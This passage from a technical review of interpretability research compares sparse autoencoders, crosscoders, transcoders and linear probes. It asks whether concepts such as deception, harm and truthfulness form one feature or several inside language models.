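The theory also predicts that SAEs trained on different texts will share features. Peng and colleagues trained 16,384-feature SAEs on five collections of text, including one drawn from Wikipedia-based datasets and one that excluded them. Between 26 and 59 per cent of features matched, depending on the pair of collections. With principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which data vary most, the median match was 1 per cent and the highest was 15 per cent. Similarity between the collections therefore can't alone explain the SAEs' agreement.

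#### A parent feature that comes back

The most surprising prediction concerns feature splitting. If a broad feature and its narrower subtypes are all atoms, a large enough SAE should contain all of them, even if the broad feature disappeared at intermediate sizes. Peng and colleagues looked for this in word prefixes, city locations and species classification. On average, SAEs with 65,536 or 131,072 features were best at recovering every level of these hierarchies.

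The pattern is clear for the letter "a" in the Gemini SAEs. For each two-letter beginning, the table gives the percentage of words that activate the best "starts with a" feature.

| Dictionary size | Sparsity budget | "ah" | "ab" | "ap" | "as" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 32 | 100 | 96 | 88 | 99 |
| 2,048 | 32 | 100 | 24 | 34 | 39 |
| 131,072 | 128 | 100 | 95 | 93 | 98 |

At the middle size, separate features for "ab", "ap" and "as" cover most of those words instead. At the largest size, the general feature covers them again, and the specific features remain.

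But the sparsity budget changes along with the dictionary size, and it seems to be the main cause of the dip. When Peng and colleagues gave the smaller SAEs a budget of 128 as well, the dip disappeared. To see why the budget matters, suppose every cat activates the atoms "pet" and "cat", and every dog activates "pet" and "dog". An SAE limited to one active feature per animal has to learn "pet-cat" and "pet-dog", and has no feature for pets in general. If it can use two active features per animal and its dictionary has room for three, it can learn all three atoms.

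This is encouraging, since a larger budget is easy to provide. But choosing the correct budget requires knowing how many atoms are active at once, and nobody knows that number. The simulations suggest that a roughly correct budget is good enough, while one that is much too small makes the features' activity less stable across sizes.

Like the results from the astronomy embeddings described above, these results may not carry over to chat models, and Peng and colleagues suggest testing the residual stream next. They didn't test deception, harm, refusal or any other safety concept. Even for geography, no SAE could reliably detect a city's continent from its name, so they embedded the question "what continent is [city] in" instead. A feature for deception might likewise show up with some prompts and not others.

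### The same inputs, different directions

Even if atoms exist, a hierarchy leaves some directions undetermined. Let *P* and *C* be the directions of a parent and a child, such as "deception" and "lie", and let *p* and *c* be their strengths. Then

pP + cC = (p + λc)P + c(C − λP)

for any number λ. Multiplying out the right-hand side gives λ*cP* twice with opposite signs, and the two terms cancel. The child is active only when the parent is, so for any λ of zero or more, *p* + λ*c* is positive on exactly the same inputs as *p*. The child's strength is still *c*. We can therefore subtract any non-negative multiple of the parent's direction from the child's without changing the activation or the inputs on which either feature is active.

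In this example, both features have strength 1 on a lie, with "deception" along (1, 0) and "lie" along (0, 1). The activation is (1, 1) in every row below.

| λ | Strength of "deception" | Direction of "lie" | Cosine between "deception" and "lie" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | (0, 1) | 0 |
| 1 | 2 | (−1, 1) | −0.71 |
| 2 | 3 | (−2, 1) | −0.89 |

The value of λ also affects how similar two children of the same parent look. Suppose "omission" has its own direction at right angles to the other two, and we rewrite it with the same λ as "lie". The cosine between "lie" and "omission" is 0 when λ is 0, 0.5 when λ is 1 and 0.8 when λ is 2. A researcher comparing the two directions could conclude that lies and omissions are unrelated or closely related, depending on which version the SAE learned.

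The theorem for hierarchies guarantees only that a large enough SAE learns which inputs activate the parent and each child. So unity by count, which depends on whether one feature covers all the cases, could have a definite answer, but unity by direction has none.

Negative values of λ in this identity correspond to absorption. With λ = −1, the strength of "deception" on this lie falls to 0 and the direction of "lie" becomes (1, 1), so the specific feature has absorbed the general one. Peng and colleagues rule this out by assuming that a child can be stronger than its parent, in which case absorption would sometimes require the parent's strength to be negative. If a lie feature in a real model were never stronger than the deception feature, their argument would not rule out absorption.

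### Why another theory predicts endless splitting

Dorrell (2026) reaches nearly the opposite conclusion in *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries*. Dorrell studies how dictionaries trained with a penalty on the total strength of the active features change as they get wider. As with the blue square, a single feature pointing straight at an input has a lower penalty than two features that add up to it. If the dictionary can be wide enough, the best one therefore has a separate feature for every distinct direction in which an input lies from a central point, except for inputs too close to that point to be worth representing.

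This describes a limit that nobody will reach. The guarantee that training can't get stuck in a worse solution requires about *N*²/2 features for *N* inputs, which is 500 billion for a million inputs. Dorrell calls the setting unrealistic. The pressure towards finer categories also exists at ordinary sizes, but it competes with the need to represent everything else.

Dorrell also proves that an optimal dictionary of this kind never contains a feature that is active only when another one is. It can't contain "dog" and "labrador" as parent and child, so it must split "dog" or let "labrador" absorb part of it. A GPT-2 SAE had no such parent-child pairs among 14 million pairs of features on its own training data. Peng and colleagues, by contrast, found 114,762 in their largest Gemini SAE.

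The two findings seem to contradict each other partly because they use different definitions. In the Gemini SAE, a parent and child counted as a pair only if the parent was active on roughly 70 per cent or more of the child's inputs. Dorrell's result excludes pairs in which the child never occurs alone. The SAEs also differ in how they enforce sparsity. A sparsity penalty favours using one feature instead of two, whereas a fixed budget does not, as long as two features fit within it. This difference is probably the main reason the theories disagree.

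### Features with more than one dimension

Both theories assign each feature a single direction, but some concepts may need more than one. Days of the year and colours, for instance, appear to form circles in some models' activations. A circle takes up two dimensions, so no single direction captures it. Researchers call such curved structures feature manifolds.

Dalili and Mahdavi (2026), in *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability*, calculate how many directions an SAE needs to cover a feature of this kind. Let the feature have *d* dimensions and size *t*, let ε be the largest error allowed, and let *k* be the number of directions that may be active on it at once. If *k* is less than *d*, the number of directions must be at least

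C(t/ε)^((d − k)/k)

where *C* doesn't depend on the error. For a circle with one active direction, the exponent is 1, so a tenfold reduction in error takes about ten times as many directions. In an SAE whose strengths can't be negative, 32 evenly spaced directions keep the error within 10 per cent of the circle's radius, and 315 keep it within 1 per cent.

If two directions can be active together, three directions 120 degrees apart can reconstruct the circle exactly. The proof therefore shows that SAEs with one direction per feature must split a multidimensional feature into many pieces, but only for SAEs that can activate fewer directions at once than the feature has dimensions.

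A penalty on total strength brings the splitting back even when the budget is large enough. With three directions, a point on a circle of radius 1 that lies midway between two of them needs both at strength 1, for a total of 2, whereas a direction pointing straight at it would need only 1. Dalili and Mahdavi prove that, under such a penalty, adding directions to the compact solution lowers the loss.

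| Theory | Sparsity rule | What each concept looks like | Effect of a larger dictionary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peng and colleagues | Fixed budget that matches the data | One direction with varying strength | Common atoms stay and rarer ones join them |
| Dorrell | Penalty on total strength | No assumption | Categories keep getting finer |
| Dalili and Mahdavi | Penalty, or a budget below the feature's dimensions | Two or more dimensions | The concept is spread over more directions |

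Some evidence suggests that the sparsity rule matters in practice. Dalili and Mahdavi trained several kinds of SAE on the same GPT-2 data and found a mean absorption of 0.27 for a standard ReLU SAE and 0.11 for one that keeps a fixed number of entries. The designs also differ in other ways, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the rule.

They also propose a new kind of SAE whose basic unit is a group of directions, so a circle can be a single unit. In a simplified setting with one feature present at a time, they prove that the best solution uses exactly one group, provided the group has enough directions. On the first-letter test, mean absorption in GPT-2 fell from 37 per cent with existing SAEs to 7 per cent with the new design, and in Mistral 7B it fell from 24 to 18 per cent. The researcher has to choose the group size, so the count still depends on a design decision.

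#### Do real SAEs tile manifolds?

Covering a manifold with many narrow features, called tiling, could also crowd out other concepts. Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, treat an SAE as having a fixed number of features to divide among concepts. If every concept has one direction, the SAE learns the most common concepts first, as in the recovery principle. But if one very common concept is a manifold, and tiling it more finely keeps lowering the SAE's loss, that concept can take up most of the features. In one simulation, an SAE with 100 million features discovered only 3 million concepts.

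Whether this happens in real models is unresolved. Michaud and colleagues found that SAEs tiled a circle when every point was the same distance from the centre. When the distance varied, they didn't, and extra features soon stopped helping. A likely reason is that a ReLU feature activates when a weighted sum passes a threshold, which picks out a neat arc only if all the points are equally far from the centre. The proof by Dalili and Mahdavi assumes the best possible feature strengths for each input, which a simple encoder may not be able to produce.

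Peng and colleagues reply that a circle in the activations is compatible with ordinary atoms. They took twelve month-related features from their largest Gemini SAE and recorded their activation strengths on all 366 dates of the year. These strengths reproduced the curved structure of the dates even without the features' directions. On this account, the calendar is a set of atoms with overlapping activity. The demonstration is suggestive, though the researchers picked the features by inspection. It also does not settle the number, since the same dates could count as twelve features or as one two-dimensional structure.

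### Variation between training runs

If SAEs recover real parts of a model, two training runs that differ only in their random starting point should find the same ones. Paulo and Belrose reported in 2025 that SAEs trained on the same data learn different features. Peng and colleagues repeated the comparison for three sizes of Gemini SAE:

| Dictionary size | Features matched in a second run | Features matched in every larger SAE |
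|---|---|---|
| 512 | 91.8% | 59.2% |
| 4,096 | 87.0% | 72.6% |
| 32,768 | 54.5% | 48.5% |

Nearly half of the features in the 32,768-feature SAE had no counterpart in a second run of the same size. Chance in training could therefore explain much of the failure of features to persist at that size, with splitting explaining less of it.

The atomic theory can explain this: common atoms should be stable, but a large dictionary also has a long tail of rare features that training may or may not find. Consistent with this, a feature's frequency predicted well whether it persisted in larger SAEs. At 32,768 features, the AUROC was 0.80 for Gemini and 0.91 for Nemotron.

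Feature counts may be less reliable for safety concepts such as deception. Deception is rare in ordinary text, so its features may well be among the rare ones that differ between SAE training runs. A count from one SAE would then partly reflect chance. A researcher could guard against this by training several SAEs and counting only the features that recur, or by adding many examples of deception to the training data.

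Agreement between different models is lower still. About 11,000 of the 131,072 features in the largest Gemini SAE, or 8 per cent, matched a feature in the Nemotron SAE at a correlation of 0.7. That is many matches, but it gives little support to the idea that the correct number of features for a concept would be the same in every model.

### Many explanations of one small network

Even a unique set of features wouldn't guarantee a unique account of how the network uses them. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) studied networks small enough that they could check nearly every possible explanation. One network had two hidden layers of three neurons and computed XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1.

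The researchers found 85 parts of the network that compute XOR perfectly on their own. They then matched the neurons in each part to logic gates in every consistent way, which gave an average of 536 interpretations per part and about 45,500 in total. They also started from two known algorithms for XOR and looked for places where the network might implement them. They found 159 where changing a step of the algorithm always had the same effect on the output as changing the matching neurons.

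These explanations can disagree about which concepts the network represents. A network could compute XOR by checking that at least one input is on and that they are not both on. It could also check whether only the first is on or only the second is. The first algorithm uses "both inputs are on" as an intermediate concept, and the second doesn't. If both algorithms pass the test, the test can't show whether the network represents that concept.

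The median number of interpretations found by starting from parts of the network rose from 38 to 910,000 as the hidden layers grew from two to five neurons. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number, at least up to four gates. Méloux and colleagues also trained a larger network to distinguish handwritten zeros from ones, and its last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid parts.

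A defender of atomic features could reply that XOR has only four distinct inputs apart from noise, far less variety than the uniqueness theorem requires. Language models perform a vast number of tasks, and in these experiments more tasks meant fewer explanations. This reply is reasonable but untested, and Méloux and colleagues argue that anyone who expects the problem to disappear at scale should show why. The theorem also covers only how a model represents a text, not how later layers use that representation, so it can't settle whether a concept behaves as one thing under intervention.

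Méloux and colleagues discuss two ways forward. One is to accept several explanations as long as each predicts the network's behaviour or helps people control it. The other is to tighten the criteria, for example by requiring an explanation to account for the parts of the network it leaves out. In their experiments, preferring the simplest explanation still left more than one candidate.

### Does there have to be one right level?

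Some philosophers question whether each network has a single correct decomposition. In *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025) argue that researchers treat feature splitting as a problem because they assume it does. Biologists study ecosystems, organisms, organs and cells without asking which level is the real one. They can take a neuron's firing as a basic step in one explanation and explain the firing itself in another. On this pluralist view, a decomposition is good if it helps people understand, predict and change what the network does, and different purposes may call for different decompositions.

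This is persuasive for a case like base64. "Base64" and "digits in base64" are both sensible categories, and it would be odd to call only one of them real. But a change of level can't explain every disagreement between SAEs. Two training runs with the same settings are meant to describe the network at the same level, and their features still differ. A "starts with S" feature that misses "short" isn't a coarser or finer description of anything. Pluralists can also reject such features for predicting badly, so they don't have to accept every decomposition.

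Atomic features and pluralism are also more compatible than they first appear. The largest Gemini SAE has features for food, potatoes and hash browns, and each narrower feature is active mostly on texts that also activate the broader one before it. Even if this dictionary were correct, it wouldn't give a single number for food, because it has one feature for food in general and dozens for particular kinds.

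If the correct dictionary contained features for deception, lies and omissions, whether deception counted as one thing or two would still depend on the purpose. Someone who wanted a general deception alarm could treat it as one thing, and someone studying how lies differ from omissions could treat it as two. But if the dictionary had features only for lies and omissions, no choice of level would produce a single feature for deception.

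## Does a concept look more unified when layers are read together?

Suppose a model detects deception at layer 10 and the information stays in the residual stream through layer 20. Eleven single-layer SAEs could then each have a deception feature, even if no SAE splits the concept into several features. Anyone counting deception features across the whole model has to decide whether those eleven count as one.

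*Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing* (Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of two concepts that persist through five layers. From the third layer on, the model also represents a third concept, which it computes by combining the first two. Separate SAEs for each layer would need 13 features: five for each of the original concepts and three for the combination. A crosscoder, which is a dictionary trained on all five layers at once, would ideally need only three.

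### How a crosscoder works

A crosscoder has one list of feature strengths, *z*, for all the layers it covers, but separate weights for reading and rebuilding each layer. Leaving out some constant terms, the equations are

z = ReLU(W₁h₁ + W₂h₂ + W₃h₃ + … + b)

ĥ₁ = D₁z,  ĥ₂ = D₂z,  ĥ₃ = D₃z, …

where *h₁*, *h₂* and so on are the activations of the same token at successive layers. Each feature therefore has a single strength on each token, but it has a different direction at each layer. Training minimises the sum of the reconstruction errors at all layers plus a sparsity penalty. Feature *i* contributes

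λzᵢ(‖d₁ᵢ‖ + ‖d₂ᵢ‖ + ‖d₃ᵢ‖ + …)

to the penalty, where *d₁ᵢ* is its direction at layer 1. These directions can have any length. If a feature's direction has a length near zero at some layer, the feature plays almost no part in rebuilding that layer.

### One concept with two directions

Suppose a concept has the direction (1, 0) at layer 10 and (0.1, 0.995) at layer 20. The cosine between them is 0.1. The concept is present on the same inputs at both layers, with the same strength *s*, so the activations are

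h₁₀ = s(1, 0)

h₂₀ = s(0.1, 0.995)

A crosscoder can rebuild both with one feature. Its encoder could take half of the strength from each layer, and its decoder would use (1, 0) at layer 10 and (0.1, 0.995) at layer 20. Other methods give different counts:

| Method | Features | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| One SAE per layer, features matched by direction | 2 | The cosine is only 0.1 |
| One dictionary with the same directions at every layer | 2 | A single direction would leave 45 per cent of the squared activation unexplained |
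| One SAE per layer, features matched by activity | 1 | The strengths are identical on every input |
| Crosscoder | 1 | One list of strengths rebuilds both layers |

The model is the same in every row. The count depends on whether features are treated as the same because they share a direction or because they are active on the same inputs. Lindsey and colleagues point out that an earlier method by Yun and colleagues used direction, while crosscoders use activity. Clustering the features of ordinary SAEs by their activity could in principle give the same result as a crosscoder, but randomness in SAE training makes this difficult.

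A cosine as low as 0.1 between a feature's directions in two layers is plausible. Lindsey and colleagues trained a crosscoder on all the layers of an 18-layer model. Most features' directions were much more stable across layers than chance would predict, but they still drifted substantially, even across layers where the feature remained strong. One feature persisted through the whole model while its direction changed rapidly. An experiment on activations before and after an MLP suggests that this drift may occur because MLPs preserve the content of many features but change their directions.

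The layers of the 18-layer model also shared a good deal of structure. With the same total number of features, a crosscoder reached a much lower loss than 18 separate SAEs. However, finding the shared structure took more computation, and the crosscoder needed about twice as much as the SAEs to reach a given loss.

### How the penalty affects merging

The sparsity rule influences whether a crosscoder merges layers, just as it influences whether an SAE splits concepts. In the example above, a crosscoder could use one shared feature or two features that each rebuild one layer. Both options are exact. With *s* = 1 and directions of length one, their costs are:

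| Solution | Penalty on the sum of lengths | Penalty on the joint length | Active features |
|---|---|---|---|
| One shared feature | 2 | 1.41 | 1 |
| One feature per layer | 2 | 2 | 2 |

Lindsey and colleagues used a penalty that sums the lengths of a feature's directions at each layer. Merging features from different layers into one doesn't change this penalty, but it frees a dictionary entry for something else. A penalty can instead use the joint length, which treats a feature's directions at all layers as one long list of numbers. Merging lowers this penalty directly, and it also helps meet a limit on the number of active features.

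In *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, Delisle and Tan (2026) trained crosscoders on layers 12 and 16 of Pythia-1.4B, a small open model. They counted the features that had at least 90 per cent of their length at one layer, and found that the count depended on how the crosscoder enforced sparsity. Crosscoders with a joint-length penalty or a fixed number of active features had none. With the sum-of-lengths penalty, the count varied with the penalty's strength, λ. At the strongest setting, about 1 per cent of features were specific to layer 16 and almost none to layer 12. At the weakest, 21 per cent were specific to layer 16 and 7 per cent to layer 12, but over 2,700 features were active at once, so the crosscoder was hardly sparse.

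A crosscoder that never produces layer-specific features can't provide much evidence that a particular concept spans both layers. Researchers who want to know whether deception persists through the model should use a training rule that allows layer-specific features, so that a negative result is possible.

### Truth at different depths

Studies of truthfulness show why activity on the same inputs can be a misleading criterion. In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) trained linear probes to separate true from false statements at every layer of four open chat models. They focused on Llama 3.1 8B, which has 32 layers. The statements included simple facts ("The city of Paris is in France"), negations ("The city of Paris is not in Australia"), conjunctions of two facts, counting tasks and sums. Each probe took the activation at the last token as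 input.

Probes could read truth at different depths for different tasks. For simple facts, negations and conjunctions, they were almost perfect by the early to middle layers. Truth emerged much later for arithmetic and for statements that required counting, such as "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in Germany", followed by five cities. When the list had only two cities, truth emerged early, probably because the model could check each city without counting.

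A researcher who looked only at an early layer would therefore find factual truth but no arithmetic truth. At layer 25, however, a probe trained on one-step sums reached an average AUROC of 0.96 on facts, negations and conjunctions. Judged by how well the probe transfers, simple arithmetic truth and factual truth look fairly unified there.

#### Why early probes get negations backwards

A high score at an early layer can also be misleading. From layer 4 onward, probes trained on plain statements were nearly perfect on other plain statements. But at layers 4 to 10 their AUROC on negated statements was close to 0, meaning they almost always ranked false negated statements above true ones. In the middle layers, the same kind of probe worked well on both plain and negated statements.

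Poulis and colleagues conclude that early probes may capture surface features instead of truth. A signal for whether the city and the country belong together would produce this pattern. It is present in both the true statement "Paris is in France" and the false statement "Paris is not in France".

The inversion follows from a simple model with two directions. Let *G* be a general truth direction and *P* a direction whose relation to truth reverses under negation, with strengths *g* and *p*. Changing a statement from false to true shifts the activation by

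gG + pP for plain statements

gG − pP for negated statements

If *G* and *P* have length one and are at right angles, the cosine between these shifts is

(g² − p²)/(g² + p²)

Whenever *p* is larger than *g*, the cosine is negative and a probe trained on plain statements ranks negated ones in reverse. At layer 7, Poulis and colleagues found that *P* explained about 38 per cent of the truth-related variance and *G* about 10 per cent. If these shares are proportional to *p*² and *g*², the cosine is roughly −0.58.

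At layer 12, *G* and *P* each explained about 33 per cent, which gives a cosine of 0. By layer 16, *G* explained more than *P*, and *P* was fading. Comparing directions from plain and negated statements could therefore make truth look like two opposed things, two unrelated things or one thing, depending on the layer.

#### The two-dimensional truth subspace

Bürger and colleagues proposed in 2024 that models represent truth in a two-dimensional subspace containing both *G* and *P*. This explained why probes trained on plain statements fail on negations. But they analysed only one layer, layer 12 for this model, where the two directions happen to be equally important. Poulis and colleagues argue that the subspace is a stage in the model's processing, not a lasting property of how it represents truth.

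This seems right for the statements about cities, since the balance between *G* and *P* changes steadily on either side of layer 12. The earlier measurement is still correct, because truth does vary along two directions at layer 12, and anyone placing a detector there needs to allow for both.

#### Prompts and harder tasks

Even in later layers, truth doesn't look unified across all tasks. At layer 25, a probe trained on two-city lists had an AUROC of only 0.57 on five-city lists. A probe trained on five-city lists reached 0.82, so the poor transfer can't be due to a complete lack of readable information about truth in those lists. Probes trained on two-step sums scored below 0.65 on three-step sums. These results fit the proposal, discussed with linear probes below, that truth directions range from general to task-specific.

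Probe directions also depend on the prompt. When Poulis and colleagues put "Is the following correct?" before a statement and "Answer:" after it, the directions for simple facts became almost orthogonal to those found without a prompt. With only the question, the directions were close to those found without a prompt, so the question alone doesn't explain the change.

These findings have some limits. Harder statements were also longer, and the probes were all linear and read only the last token. The models had between 2 and 9 billion parameters, so larger ones may behave differently.

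#### What a crosscoder might do with these signals

Suppose an early layer represents whether a city and country match, and a later layer represents whether the statement is true. These are different concepts, but they agree on every plain statement, such as "Paris is in France". If 95 per cent of the training statements are plain, a crosscoder could use one feature for both signals and be exactly right on those statements.

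On the other 5 per cent, exactly one of the signals is present. A feature that takes half its strength from each layer would have a strength of 0.5 on each of these statements, and would be wrong by 0.5 at both layers. If half the statements are true and both signals have strength 1, this merged feature leaves only 2.5 per cent of the squared activation unexplained. A crosscoder with a limited dictionary might well learn the merged feature despite that error and use the spare entry for another feature.

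The result would look like a single truth feature that persists from early to late layers. A researcher couldn't detect the mistake from the feature's changing direction, because directions also drift when a concept stays the same, so they would have to test the feature on negated statements. The same problem could arise with deception if an early layer responds to a nervous tone, a later layer responds to an intention to mislead, and the tone and intention usually occur together in the training data.

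Lindsey and colleagues found shared features that may play different roles when they applied a crosscoder to two models instead of several layers. They compared Claude 3 Sonnet, an Anthropic chat model, with the base model it was trained from. Most shared features had similar directions in both models, but for a few thousand the similarity was very low or negative. The researchers suspect that the chat model uses these concepts in a new way, though they didn't investigate further.

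### Do crosscoder features really span layers?

A feature can have a long direction at every layer even when the crosscoder detects it from only one or two. In *fmxcoders*, Demou, Koromilas and colleagues (2026) measured both properties in crosscoders trained on eight middle-layer positions of four small models. To measure how many layers a feature depends on, they set each layer's input to the crosscoder to zero in turn, recorded how much the feature's strength changed, and divided the sum of the changes by the largest one. The result is 1 if the feature depends on a single layer and 8 if it depends equally on all of them.

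In Pythia-410M, standard crosscoder features scored about 2 on average, meaning that their activity depended mainly on about two layers. The equivalent score based on the lengths of their directions was above 7, which alone would suggest that the typical feature spans nearly all the layers.

A low score doesn't show that the concept is absent from the other layers. In the example with cosine 0.1, the encoder could read the full strength from layer 10 and ignore layer 20. The feature would then score only 1, even though the concept is present at both layers and the crosscoder rebuilds both exactly. The score describes how the crosscoder detects the concept, and the encoder needs only one layer when several contain the same information.

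Demou and colleagues built each feature's weights from a smaller set of components shared across layers (factorisation). They also randomly hid 5 per cent of the layer inputs while still requiring the crosscoder to rebuild every layer (masking). Together, these two changes to the training roughly doubled the average dependence score. The table shows how well each dictionary's features detected labels in six text-classification tasks, as an average F1 score out of 100.

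| Model | Separate SAEs | Standard crosscoder | Factorised | Factorised and masked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 65.7 | 67.6 | 78.3 | 73.5 |
| Pythia-410M | 65.0 | 47.4 | 74.3 | 68.1 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 64.6 | 47.0 | 78.4 | 71.2 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 64.8 | 51.2 | 81.9 | 73.0 |

Standard crosscoders did worse than separate SAEs on three of the four models, so reading layers together doesn't automatically give better concepts. The new designs did better than both. But factorisation without masking had the highest scores everywhere, even though it didn't raise the dependence score. The features' improvement as detectors therefore doesn't seem to come from spreading their activity over more layers.

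The factorised and masked crosscoders also had more features with a recognisable meaning. For Gemma 2 2B, GPT-4o-mini, the OpenAI model used as the judge, classed 3,319 of the 16,384 features as meaningful, compared with 405 for the standard crosscoder. A feature for US states and cities depended on many layers, while a digit detector depended on one. Demou and colleagues caution that the judge isn't always reliable, and the results come from one training run per model and design. Masking also rewards features that remain readable when a layer is missing, so it favours persistent concepts by design.

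### Following features from one layer to the next

Researchers can give each layer its own dictionary of features and train the dictionaries to correspond, instead of making all layers share one list. Kaneko, Niwa and Baldwin (2026), in *Sparse-to-Sparse Feature Learning for Cross-Layer Analysis and Steering*, trained the features at each layer to predict the features at the next. They then calculated how strongly each feature's direction would activate every feature in the next layer, and what share of the total the five strongest connections accounted for.

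In GPT-2 Large, that share was 23 per cent for ordinary SAEs, 37 per cent for crosscoders and 55 per cent for the new method. This comparison favours the new method because its training objective rewards something similar to what the share measures. Steering provides more independent evidence. For the same overall change in the model's output, the new method had the largest effect in 15 of 16 combinations of model and task.

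Using the same encoder for every layer gave only 21 per cent, less than training separate SAEs. Evidently, giving a feature the same label at every layer isn't enough to make it the same feature.

Kaneko and colleagues also followed individual features through several layers. A feature that responded to praise such as "excellent performance" had a clear successor at each layer from 14 to 17. A feature for speech split into one for what someone said and another for who said it. Some attribution features merged, and a feature for local syntax gradually lost its successor. A concept can therefore count as one thing at one layer and two at the next. If deception behaved like the speech feature, a single number for the whole model would not show where lies and omissions separated.

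### Which crosscoder features come back in a second run

Crosscoders, like SAEs, can learn different features in each training run. Delisle and Tan trained crosscoders on layers 12 and 16 of Pythia-1.4B from three random starting points. Of the 50 features whose removal raised reconstruction error the most, only about 3 per cent had a counterpart in another run, compared with 73 per cent of all features.

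The cause is a few extremely large values, known as massive activations, which many models use to control attention. In the middle layers of the ten language models that Delisle and Tan studied, these values put 70 to 99.9 per cent of the variance in activations along one direction. A dictionary that limits only the number of active features can rebuild this direction from many different combinations of features that point partly along it, as long as their other components cancel out. Each run finds a different combination, and removing any of its features breaks the cancellation and causes a large error.

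Delisle and Tan therefore removed the dominant direction from each layer before training and added it back to the reconstruction. The share of top-50 features that recurred rose to 93 per cent. Removing a random direction instead did not produce this increase.

The problem was just as severe when both inputs to the crosscoder were identical copies of layer 12, so it isn't specific to comparing layers. In that test, only 3 per cent of the top features recurred before the correction and 91 per cent after it. Across four pairs of inputs, the correction raised this share from 3–4 per cent to 83–93 per cent.

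But the correction hardly changed the dictionary as a whole. Between 60 and 73 per cent of all features recurred with or without it. The correction makes a list of the most important features far more trustworthy, but a concept whose features rank lower could still have a different number of features in each run.

### Cross-layer transcoders

A crosscoder in its basic form reads all layers at once, so a later layer can influence whether a feature counts as active at an earlier one. That is fine for describing activations, but information in a model flows from earlier layers to later ones. A cross-layer transcoder follows this order. Each feature reads the residual stream at one layer and helps to predict what the MLPs write at that layer and all later ones. The predicted MLP output at layer 3, for example, is

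ŷ₃ = D₁₃z₁ + D₂₃z₂ + D₃₃z₃

where *z₁* lists the strengths of the features that read layer 1, and *D₁₃* contains their directions for writing to layer 3.

Another criterion for unity is whether the model computes the concept only once. If a model detects a threat at layer 10 and later MLPs only strengthen or redirect that signal, one transcoder feature can account for all of it. If layer 20 detects the threat again from information that wasn't available at layer 10, a second transcoder feature has to detect it there. A crosscoder might use a single feature in both cases, because it doesn't need to distinguish a signal that persists from one that the model computes twice.

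The transcoder's simpler account may not match the steps the model takes. Where the transcoder links layer 1 directly to layer 10, the model may have used every layer in between, and Lindsey and colleagues warn that the two causal descriptions probably differ. Barez and colleagues report that when a cross-layer transcoder replaced all the MLPs in an 18-layer model, the most likely next token stayed the same on only about half of the prompts. The compute required also rises steeply with depth, since each layer needs a decoder for itself and every later layer.

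### Grouping features by hand

The best-known use of a cross-layer transcoder is in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025). The researchers trained one with 30 million features on Claude 3.5 Haiku, a smaller Anthropic model, and graphed how the features influence each other and the output on individual prompts. The graphs were complex even after the researchers removed unimportant features, so they combined features with related meanings and similar roles by hand into groups called supernodes.

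"On the Biology of a Large Language Model" describes groups of features for Dallas, Texas, capitals and saying "Austin" in response to the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is". Inhibiting the Dallas group weakened the Texas group but had little effect on a group for saying a capital. When the Texas group was replaced with a group for California, the model answered "Sacramento".

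Circuit tracing shows a similar pattern in refusal. When a user spells out "bomb" letter by letter and asks how to make one, features for bombs and weapons activate a cluster of features for harmful requests and refusals, which then makes the first word of the refusal more likely. Harm looks more unified at the later step, where separate features for particular dangers feed into a general response.

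But the general cluster is itself a group of features that the researchers put together by hand. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge that their diagrams are "highly distilled and subjectively determined simplifications". A finer grouping might separate recognising a harmful request from declining it. Anyone who cites such a diagram as evidence that a model has one representation of harm is therefore partly citing the researchers' choice of groups.

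The choice of groups isn't arbitrary, because the researchers fixed them before measuring the effects of changing them and couldn't redraw the Texas group to fit the result. Still, inhibiting a whole group tests only the combined effect of its members. A group of five features could produce the expected effect even if only two of them contributed, or if each contributed for a different reason. Inhibiting the members one at a time, on several kinds of harmful request, would show whether they have the same role.

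## Do linear probes find one direction for a concept or several?

Linear probes avoid some of these choices, because they have no dictionary size or sparsity budget. A probe always returns one direction for the labelled examples it is trained on, so researchers test whether a concept has several directions by training a probe on each kind of case and comparing the results. Even with the same model and type of probe, the answer can change depending on which cases go into training and how researchers measure similarity. For example, studies using much the same kind of probe have reached nearly opposite conclusions about whether truthfulness has one direction or several.

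### Truth probes for seven tasks

Azizian, Kirchhof and colleagues (2025) argue in *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks* that linear probes find several directions for truth. They had Qwen 2.5 7B, a chat model from Alibaba, answer questions from seven datasets covering general knowledge, reading comprehension, biology and mathematics. For each dataset, they trained a linear probe on the activation at the end of each answer to predict whether the answer was correct.

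Most pairs of probes had a cosine similarity below 0.5, and most probes did poorly on datasets they weren't trained on. The exceptions were probes trained on datasets with similar content. For example, the probes for TriviaQA and Natural Questions, which both test general knowledge, had a cosine similarity above 0.7 and transferred well. Azizian and colleagues also trained sparse probes, which use only some of the 3,584 numbers in each activation. Most pairs of sparse probes overlapped by less than 15 per cent in which numbers they used. The researchers conclude that models probably have several "geometries of truth" that can't be reconciled.

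"Orthogonal" seems too strong for these cosines. Random directions in a space this large have cosines very close to zero, so a value of 0.3 would suggest some overlap. The sparse probes are also hard to interpret, because if several numbers in an activation rise and fall together, a sparse probe may keep any one of them. Two probes could therefore use different numbers that carry the same information. Training sparse probes on two halves of one dataset would provide a baseline for how much they differ when the concept is the same.

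The probes' failure to transfer between datasets is stronger evidence for several directions, because it doesn't depend on a measure of similarity. Even probes trained on six of the datasets did much worse on the seventh than a probe trained on that dataset. But a probe trained on all seven did only slightly worse than the seven specialised probes, so a single direction could work for every task.

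### Five kinds of truth and two unusual kinds of lie

In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) try to reconcile the two sides by proposing that a model has some truth directions that work for all kinds of statement, some that work for only one kind, and others in between. They tested this mainly on Llama 3.3 70B, a chat model from Meta, using the same type of linear probe at the same layer throughout.

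Their datasets cover five kinds of truth:

| Kind | Example of a true or acceptable case |
|---|---|
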